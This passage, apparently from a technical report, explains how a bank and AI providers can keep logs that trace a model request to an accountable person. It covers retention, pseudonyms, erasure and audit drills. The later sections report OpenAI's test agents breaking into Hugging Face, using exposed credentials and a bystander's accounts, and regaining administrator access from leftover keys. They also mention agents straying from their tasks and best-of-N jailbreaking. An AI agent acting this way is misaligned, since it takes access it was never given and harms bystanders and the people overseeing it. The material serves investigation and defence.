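A log that only the provider holds is of little use when the provider is the suspect. For both kinds of dispute, it works best if the bank keeps the text and the signed replies, while the provider keeps the facts of use and the hashes. Either company could still lose or withhold its part, but neither could rewrite the exchange without contradicting the other's records.

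### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention removes the content of an exchange but not necessarily the facts of use, such as which account sent a request and when. It removes content from OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, which can also contain metadata derived from that content, such as the results of OpenAI's safety classifiers. Anthropic keeps its feed of account activity for six years.

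| Fact that can remain | What it supports for 14:03:07 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time and request identifier | The bank's account sent a request | What the request asked for |
| Model version | The restricted model handled it | Whether the model helped or refused |
| Length of the request and response | A very long response was probably not a plain refusal | What the response contained |
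| Classifier result | Software flagged, or did not flag, a type of misuse | Whether the software was right |
| Hash of the text | A copy that the bank produces later is genuine | Everything, if nobody has a copy |

Patterns in these facts can suggest how a model was being used. Three hundred requests of nearly equal length within ten minutes could be best-of-N jailbreaking or an automated job that checks 300 files, and only the text of the requests would show which. A provider may not keep every fact in the table, so the bank's contract should list the ones it needs and how long the provider must keep each one.

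If the provider keeps a hash, short prompts need a long random value hashed with them, as in the bank's own records. The bank has to include this value in the request, so that the provider can hash it with the text and then delete both. The bank keeps its copy of the value and can use it to prove what it sent.

Some text may survive even under Anthropic's zero data retention, because it covers only certain features and Anthropic's interface does not always block the others. Uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they expire, and data from Anthropic's code-execution tool can last 30 days. An investigator should therefore find out which features the agent used before concluding that the provider has nothing.

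### Pseudonyms that resist guessing

Details of model use are personal data if someone can connect them to the analyst, so data protection law still applies to the log after the text is moved elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, and erase it on request in certain circumstances. These duties seem to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter.

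The first step is to keep names out of the log and use pseudonyms, which the bank can make in several ways. The simplest is to hash the staff number, but this gives almost no protection. An eight-digit number has 10⁸, or 100 million, possible values. A single graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so trying every number takes at most

10⁸ ÷ 10⁹ = 0.1 seconds

A hash designed to take a tenth of a second to compute would lengthen the full search to about 116 days on one processor. But a colleague with a list of the 200 analysts' staff numbers would need only 20 seconds to try them all.

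A keyed hash prevents this. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to search even at a billion guesses a second. The protection depends on the bank's control of the key, so the bank should keep the key in a separate system that generates pseudonyms for the gateway without giving it access to the key.

Changing the key each quarter would also stop anyone without the keys from following one employee through years of records. But providers need identifiers that last longer, because their monitors look for patterns over time and a blocked user would otherwise get a new identifier every three months. The bank could change keys quarterly for its own log and send the provider a longer-lived pseudonym.

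### Erasing a person from an append-only log

If the bank uses one key for the whole staff, deleting the key erases every employee's link to the records, so the bank can't erase the link for just one person. It can instead keep a table, accessible to only a few people, that gives each employee a random pseudonym such as "analyst-7f3a". Deleting an employee's row removes only that employee's link. The signed records don't change, so every hash and signature still verifies.

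Deleting the row may not be enough. The remaining records show when "analyst-7f3a" worked, which agents they used and which manager approved their tasks, and a colleague might recognise the person from that. The bank therefore needs to be able to delete whole records, which it can do if it separates its data into three layers:

1. The append-only log holds only a hash of each evidence record. A secret random value in each record prevents guessing.
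2. The evidence records, with pseudonyms, lie in ordinary storage that allows deletion.
3. The table of names and the archive of prompts lie in two further stores, each with its own access rules.

When a retention period ends, the bank deletes the record and keeps the hash. It should also log, in a signed entry, when it deleted the record, under which rule and on whose authority. Without that entry, an investigator could not tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

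The conflict is sharper for the prompt archive, because locked storage prevents lawful deletion as well as dishonest deletion. The usual solution is to encrypt each prompt under its own key and, when a prompt must be deleted, delete the key. The locked file remains, but nobody can read it as long as every backup of the key is deleted too. A dishonest bank could use this to destroy evidence, so deleting a key should require the agreement of someone outside the team concerned, such as the data protection officer or the external auditor. If the encryption later turns out to be weak, the text may become readable again, so the bank should delete the file itself when the lock expires.

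The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal duty or to pursue or defend a legal claim. If the analyst asked for erasure during the investigation, the bank could probably refuse to erase the records relevant to it. The bank would find it much harder to justify keeping every analyst's prompts for ten years in case one became relevant.

### Who may look up a name

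Pseudonyms protect the analysts only if looking up a name is harder than looking up a log entry. The bank should publish the procedure to its staff before it needs it. One workable version is:

1. The person asking submits a written request with the identifiers of the records, the reason and the legal basis.
2. Two people from different departments approve it, and neither works on the gateway.
3. The identity system returns the name behind those records and nothing else.
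4. The system writes the lookup to its own append-only log.
5. The bank tells the analyst, immediately or once this can no longer harm the investigation.

Software can enforce the second step. The bank can split the key to the table of names into three shares, any two of which are enough to use it. No single person can then look up a name, and losing one share does not lock everyone out. Who holds the shares matters most when the bank itself is the suspect. If its own departments hold all three, an outsider cannot look up names without the bank's help. If the auditor and an independent lawyer hold one each, they can open the table together under a court order, but they could also do so improperly.

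A signed yes or no is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a user was on the approved team. Reading the text should require separate approval, since identifying the analyst doesn't require reading customers' data. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its own staff, who can read retained conversations only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that reviewers cannot change or suppress. Outside customers would have more reason to rely on that log if Anthropic also gave hashes of it to an independent party.

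### How long to keep each part

Storage costs rarely decide the question. If each of the gateway's 4,312 daily requests came with 20 kilobytes of text, a year's archive would take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The limit comes from the harm that a leak would do and from the law. Where a legal or contractual minimum applies, such as the AI Act's six months for high-risk systems, the bank starts from that. Otherwise it could begin with periods like these and adjust them with its lawyers:

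| What the bank keeps | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary requests | 30 days | Useful for finding faults, but risky to keep |
| Text of requests to the restricted model | 12 months | Complaints can arrive after six months |
| Evidence records | As long as someone could still bring a claim | They show who did what without the text |
| Names behind pseudonyms | As long as the evidence records | The records identify nobody without them |
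| Log of lookups and readings | Longer than the data it concerns | Improper access may come to light late |
| Hashes and timestamps | As long as any record depends on them | They reveal little and take up little space |

Anyone who reports or notices a problem should be able to place a legal hold, which suspends deletion of named records. The hold should cover the suspicious request and those surrounding it.

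Retention periods also have to match across companies, because the trail breaks as soon as one company deletes its link. Suppose the cloud platform replaces the gateway's request identifier with its own and deletes the table that connects the two after 90 days. From 31 August, the bank's record and the provider's flagged copy would still exist, but nobody could join them by identifier. Keeping that small table for two years would help the investigator more than keeping another year of prompts.

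Retention rules also affect some employees more than others. Security analysts write requests that look like attacks, so monitors flag their requests more often, and a provider may keep their text for two years but delete a colleague's after 30 days. The bank should tell its analysts this and, wherever it controls the copy, stop applying the longer period to text that was flagged by mistake.

### Requests from other countries

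Suppose the bank is in Frankfurt, the provider is in California and the attacked company is in Japan. The Japanese police want to know who sent the request at 14:03:07. The provider can give them at most an account and a pseudonym, because only the bank has the user's name.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require the companies it covers to hand over data they control, even if the servers are abroad. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not enough on its own to justify sending personal data out of the EU. A US provider that stores a German bank's prompts could therefore face a US order that conflicts with EU law. If the bank holds both the text and the keys, the provider has much less to hand over, and the authorities have to approach the bank. A court might still order the provider to use whatever access its monitor has, but the bank's key log would show that access.

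Choosing a storage region does not determine where all data about use is kept. OpenAI, for example, lets approved customers keep content in Europe, but this commitment does not cover what it calls system data, which includes account details, user profiles and usage statistics. OpenAI keeps this data even under zero data retention. A bank that must keep it in Europe would need a separate agreement, or should send pseudonyms that cannot be linked to users without the bank's key.

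Formal requests between governments can take many months, by which time the 30-day copies and perhaps the 12-month ones will have been deleted. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that Germany, Japan and the United States have joined, therefore lets one country ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while it prepares the full request for disclosure.

Companies can copy this arrangement in their contracts. The victim or the provider would send the bank a signed notice with the request identifiers and the period concerned. The bank would place a hold on those records and return a signed receipt with their hashes, without revealing any names or text. The hold would preserve the records even if a judge took a year to decide who may read them.

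## Tracing a use to a person and testing that the trail works

Each company that handled the 2 June request deletes records on its own schedule, so before analysing anything, the investigator should ask all of them to preserve their records of it.

### Preserving and checking the records

The notices go to the bank, the gateway's vendor, the cloud platform and the model provider on the same day. They should cover the hour before and after 14:03:07, the table that links the platform's request numbers to the gateway's, the bank's staff directory as it stood in June, and the logs of who has read or changed any of these. The investigator then copies the records, hashes each file on arrival and notes who supplied it.

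The investigator next checks the signature and time of record 1877. She gets the gateway's public key from a source other than the record, uses it to verify the signature, and checks the record against the root that the bank's auditor stored at 15:00 that day. If the gateway used one of the signature algorithms that came under suspicion in December, the auditor's root is stronger evidence than the signature.

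The times also have to be in the right order. The bank's server issued the agent's token at 14:02:50, the gateway forwarded the request just before 14:03:07, and the provider logged it at 14:03:07. A token issued after the request it supposedly authorised would mean that either a clock was wrong or a record was false.

### Joining the entries and asking for the name

The request identifier, req-6b41d9, should appear in the gateway's, the platform's and the provider's logs, with one entry per attempt in each. A second entry could be a retry, or a program may have used the same value twice. To guard against a false match, the investigator can compare the request's length or the hash of its text, which each company can record for itself. If the platform dropped the identifier, the investigator can match entries by clock time, but should keep all the resulting candidates instead of picking the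 most likely one.

The joined entries lead to "analyst-7f3a", which only the bank can match to a name. The investigator should ask who held that identifier at 14:03 on 2 June, because the directory may have changed since then. The bank should also supply the evidence behind its answer: the login at 08:56, the authorisation server's entry for token-58c1, and the staff record for that day. Without that evidence, the investigator would have to trust the bank, which may have an interest in the answer.

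### Other explanations for the same records

The records now show that an agent acting for the analyst's account sent the request. Several different events could have produced them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the analyst's session | An unfamiliar device or network address | The analyst's usual laptop, with ordinary work before and after |
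| A colleague used the analyst's computer | Door records that put the analyst elsewhere | A witness who saw the analyst at the desk |
| The agent strayed from its task | A task description that has nothing to do with the request | A task description that plainly asks for it |
| The gateway recorded the wrong person | A different name in the authorisation server's log | The same name in that log, which the gateway's operators cannot edit |
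| The analyst was running an authorised test | The supplier confirms its letter of consent | The supplier knows nothing about a test |

The investigator should look hardest for evidence against the explanation that seems most likely, and should hear the analyst's account before recording any findings. If the agent departed from its instructions, the analyst is still the accountable user, but the request is weak evidence of what the analyst intended.

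### Stating the conclusion

Confidence differs from link to link, so a single verdict on the whole claim would hide the weakest one. For the bank, the conclusion might look like this:

| Statement | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's gateway sent this request to the restricted model | Very high | Three companies' logs agree, and the record matches the auditor's root |
| The agent was acting for the analyst's account | High | The authorisation server's log agrees with the gateway's record |
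| The analyst personally set the task | Moderate | Door records and the analyst's own account |
| The request was part of an authorised test | Undecidable | The supplier has not yet replied |

The investigator should also define words such as "high", which might mean that the investigator expects to be wrong in fewer than one case in ten. The last row names the missing evidence, as Zhao's method does.

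### The attacks on South Korean banks

Investigators of real attacks rarely start with records this good. From late September to early October 2026, someone broke into a series of South Korean financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the attacks compromised the personal data of at least 68,000 people across at least seven institutions. The security firm CrowdStrike then identified servers associated with the campaign (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026).

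Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that researchers linked all the attacks to one network address. The server at that address ran ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, and had an open folder containing instructions for an AI model. Those instructions referred to a second server, whose open folders held the attacker's AI session histories, settings and memory files. In one session, the user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write a CV for a security researcher and had supplied personal details for it.

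No identity register played any part in this, as Avis (2026) points out in *Papers at the Front Door*. Avis also argues that a register would have done no better, because the attacker was "hiding behind nothing at all". That doesn't fit the police account. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the police had identified 28 network addresses and found that most of them served to conceal the attacker's traces. CrowdStrike succeeded because the attacker carelessly left a folder open, which the next attacker may not do.

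The files also produced a lead but did not identify the user. The user first gave a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later an age of 26. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter, and that nobody had been charged when the article was written on 8 October. The Telegram username in the session also appeared in other hacking activity, according to Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). That makes it more likely that the username belongs to the attacker, but it does not confirm the age or the home town.

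CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and was probably after money. It separately judged that the personal details likely belonged to the attacker, but said the evidence could not definitively identify anyone. Avis mistakenly applies the moderate confidence to the suspect's age and province. This mistake is easy to make when summarising, but it is damaging if the attacker turns out to be someone else.

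The session histories also show that a product's name may not identify the model behind it. Some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, which are other companies' models, according to CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). An investigator who asked only Anthropic for records would have missed those sessions. With the histories, each model's provider could search its logs for the same requests and identify the account that sent them, if it had kept detailed enough logs.

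### OpenAI's agents and other people's accounts

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 left much better records on both sides, but many of the account names in them belonged to bystanders.

OpenAI's later technical report explains how the two companies connected their investigations. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Together, these three details linked the investigations as a shared request identifier would have, though none was designed for that purpose, because two unrelated attacks are unlikely to share all three.

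The storage account belonged to a third party whose credential had been exposed on the internet. The agents used the account from 9 to 13 July to store attack tools and data. An agent had also found the exposed credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and passed them to other agents.

The agents also used a customer's computing environment at Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that the customer had set up an interface through which anyone on the internet could run code, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face described this environment as a base for the entire campaign. If an investigator had traced the attack to Modal and asked who held the account, the answer would have been correct, but the account holder would have been the wrong person to blame. An account can therefore be excellent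 evidence that two sets of records concern the same event even when its owner had nothing to do with it.

OpenAI had a similar problem inside its own network. Many test programs used one shared credential for the internal server that supplied them with software, so the credential alone could not identify an agent. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Its investigators could still attribute most of the intrusion to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experience is a good reason for the bank to give each agent its own identity, even when the agents never leave the bank's network.

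### Alleged distillation campaigns

Account records are weaker evidence of which company is behind a group of accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, against American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations against Chinese laboratories. Avis, summarising an article in Scientific American, writes that the companies broadly caught the campaigns by watching accounts for suspicious patterns of use.

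A pattern of this kind can show that a group of accounts probably worked together and that the answers would make useful training data, but not who received the answers or whether anyone trained a model on them. A customer testing a model thoroughly may also send many thousands of systematic questions. To link the accounts to a named company, an investigator would need further evidence, such as payment records, a network address registered to the company, or traces of the stronger model's answers in the company's own model. The US agencies may have such evidence.

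According to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Their defence does not show who ran any particular account. More monitoring might reduce that uncertainty, but one researcher in the Scientific American article fears that catching the cleverer attempts would mean sacrificing everyone's privacy.

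### Where trails end

When someone uses stolen credentials, the trail ends at the victim's account. The model provider's records may accurately show when the account sent a request and from which network address, but the investigator still needs evidence about the theft, from the victim's devices or from whoever exposed the credential. The account holder is a witness at this stage and may stop helping if treated as a suspect.

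When access to a model is resold, the provider knows the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike thought the attacker in South Korea had "likely" reached a DeepSeek model through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek's logs might identify only the reseller's account, and the reseller would hold the next record in the trail. An honest reseller that keeps a record for each customer extends the trail by one step, much as the bank's gateway does. A provider can require these records in its contracts with resellers it knows about, but it has no such contract with a customer who resells access secretly.

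Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, with no provider to log the requests or suspend an account. Any record of use is on that computer, so investigators usually have to start from the victim's systems and hope to reach the user's machine later. Stricter identity checks at the large providers would not help trace this use, and they might lead some users to run models themselves instead.

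The bank's trail is still just as useful for tracing its own staff, most of whom have no reason to hide. But when a request could have come from outside the logged route, the lack of a matching record is weak evidence of anyone's innocence or guilt.

### Planted test requests

The bank should test its trail before an investigator needs it. In the most direct test, an auditor asks a few authorised employees to send harmless requests at agreed times and keeps a sealed list of who sent what. Some weeks later, another team gets only the provider's log entries and has to name the sender of each one.

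Planted requests can reveal that the log names the wrong person, which a sample of ordinary requests often cannot. They should cover every route that staff use, including requests from agents, retries after a network fault, and requests that the gateway will refuse. Gateway operators should not know which requests are tests. If any request might trigger the provider's safety monitors, the provider should know that a test is under way, because it could otherwise suspend the whole bank's access.

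A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks when the test is small. If the team correctly traces all of 60 planted requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The reason is that at a failure rate of 5%, 60 successes in a row would happen with a probability of

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or a little under one time in twenty. A quick rule for such cases is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which here gives 3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

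### Sampling from the provider's side

Planted requests cover only the situations the auditor thought of. To cover the rest, the auditor also picks 200 of the bank's real requests at random from the provider's log and asks the bank to name the accountable user for each.

The test needs a rule for success before it begins. An entry might count as resolved if, within five working days, the bank names one person and supplies the login record behind the name. A shared account or a department's name counts as a failure. The bank must not swap a difficult entry for an easier one. To prevent anyone from steering the selection, the provider can commit to its log by publishing the root, and the auditor can choose the entries using a random value that a public beacon releases afterwards.

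Suppose the bank resolves 188 of the 200. The proportion is

*p* = 188 ÷ 200 = 0.94, or 94%

Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for proportions near 100%, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. With *n* = 200 entries and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

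which comes to 89.8% at the lower end and 96.5% at the upper end, or about 90% to 97%. On a day with 4,312 requests, the bank would therefore be unable to name the user for roughly 150 to 440 of them.

Whether 94% is good enough depends on which 12 entries failed. If they are scattered, the cause may be clerical errors. If 10 of them came from the same overnight job, the bank has one application that nobody is accountable for, and fixing it would raise the score considerably.

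The overall figure is also weak evidence about the restricted model. If one request in 20 goes to that model, a sample of 200 contains about 10 of its requests. Even if the bank resolved all 10, the true failure rate for the restricted model could be as high as 26%. The auditor should draw a separate sample of 200 from that model's requests alone.

A resolved entry may still have the wrong name. For some of the 188, the auditor should check the name against a source that the gateway's operators don't control, or ask the person whether they remember the task.

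### Sampling from the bank's side

For the second sample, the tester picks entries from the gateway's records and looks for the matching entries at the provider. This can reveal requests that the provider lost, or entries in which the two companies recorded different models. But used alone, it gives false assurance, because the sample cannot include requests that the gateway never logged.

Suppose an old application at the bank still has an API key and sends 312 of the day's 4,312 requests straight to the cloud platform. The gateway's log contains only the other 4,000, all recorded correctly. A sample from that log would score 100%, whether it had 200 entries or 2,000. In a sample of 200 from the provider's log, about 14 entries would have no gateway record, so the auditor would notice the problem.

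The provider's log also has gaps. A third list, written by neither the gateway nor the provider, can fill some of them.

| Where the sample comes from | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's log | Requests that the bank cannot link to a person | Requests that the gateway blocked or that went to another provider |
| The gateway's log | Records with no match, or a different match, at the provider | Requests that bypassed the gateway |
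| The bank's network logs and lists of agent tasks | Connections and tasks with no gateway record | Use on private devices |

If all three samples agree, large gaps inside the bank's own systems are unlikely. But proving that the log is complete requires the sequence numbers and receipts that the bank and the provider would have to agree on.

### Time to an answer

The auditor should time the whole trace, from the first notice to the named person, and record how long each company took, because the right name is of limited use once the text has been deleted. The slowest cases matter more than the average. For example, 20 trial traces might take a median of two days, but one might take 41 because the cloud platform has nobody assigned to such requests. Text kept for only 30 days would be deleted before that trace finished.

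The Hugging Face case suggests that the delay may come before the trace begins. On 20 July, OpenAI found the credentials and connected them with the intrusion at Hugging Face the same day. But the intrusion was between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about its test agents on 27 June. On-call staff linked that alert to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. When agents overloaded an internal server on 4 July, responders found signs of a serious compromise, but incident leaders did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

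A realistic drill should begin with an ambiguous alert sent to whoever is on duty that night, without telling them to expect a trace. The response should be timed from when the alert arrives. The drill succeeds only if that person recognises that the records need preserving and knows whom to call. Many otherwise good logging systems would probably fail at this point.

### Drills with revoked users

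The other drill tests what happens when someone loses permission. The bank creates a test employee with access to the restricted model, sends a few requests from the account, and then ends the employment in the personnel system, because that is where a real departure starts. The tester then tries every route the account was allowed to use and records when each one stops working.

| Route | Last successful request after revocation at 10:00 | What the bank learns |
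|---|---|---|
| Browser login | 10:04 | The personnel system updates the login server quickly |
| The user's agent | 10:08 | The agent's last token worked until it expired |
| API key issued to the user | Still working at 17:00 | Nobody linked the key to the employee |

The times here are invented, but the drill is meant to find faults like the one in the third row. The auditor should also check that the log contains the refused attempts and the time of the revocation. An investigator would need these records to distinguish a breach by the user from a delay in the bank's own systems.

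Cancelling the account is not enough if someone can still make new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a later OpenAI test used key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage to regain administrator access to an internal server. The bank's drill should include a search for keys, tokens and service accounts that the departed user created or could read.

A few months later, the auditor should ask the bank to trace one of the test employee's old requests. By then the account will be gone, the directory will have changed, and the identifier in the log may be all that remains. The trail works if the bank can still produce the employee's name and the login record that supports it, which is what someone investigating the 14:03:07 request would need.
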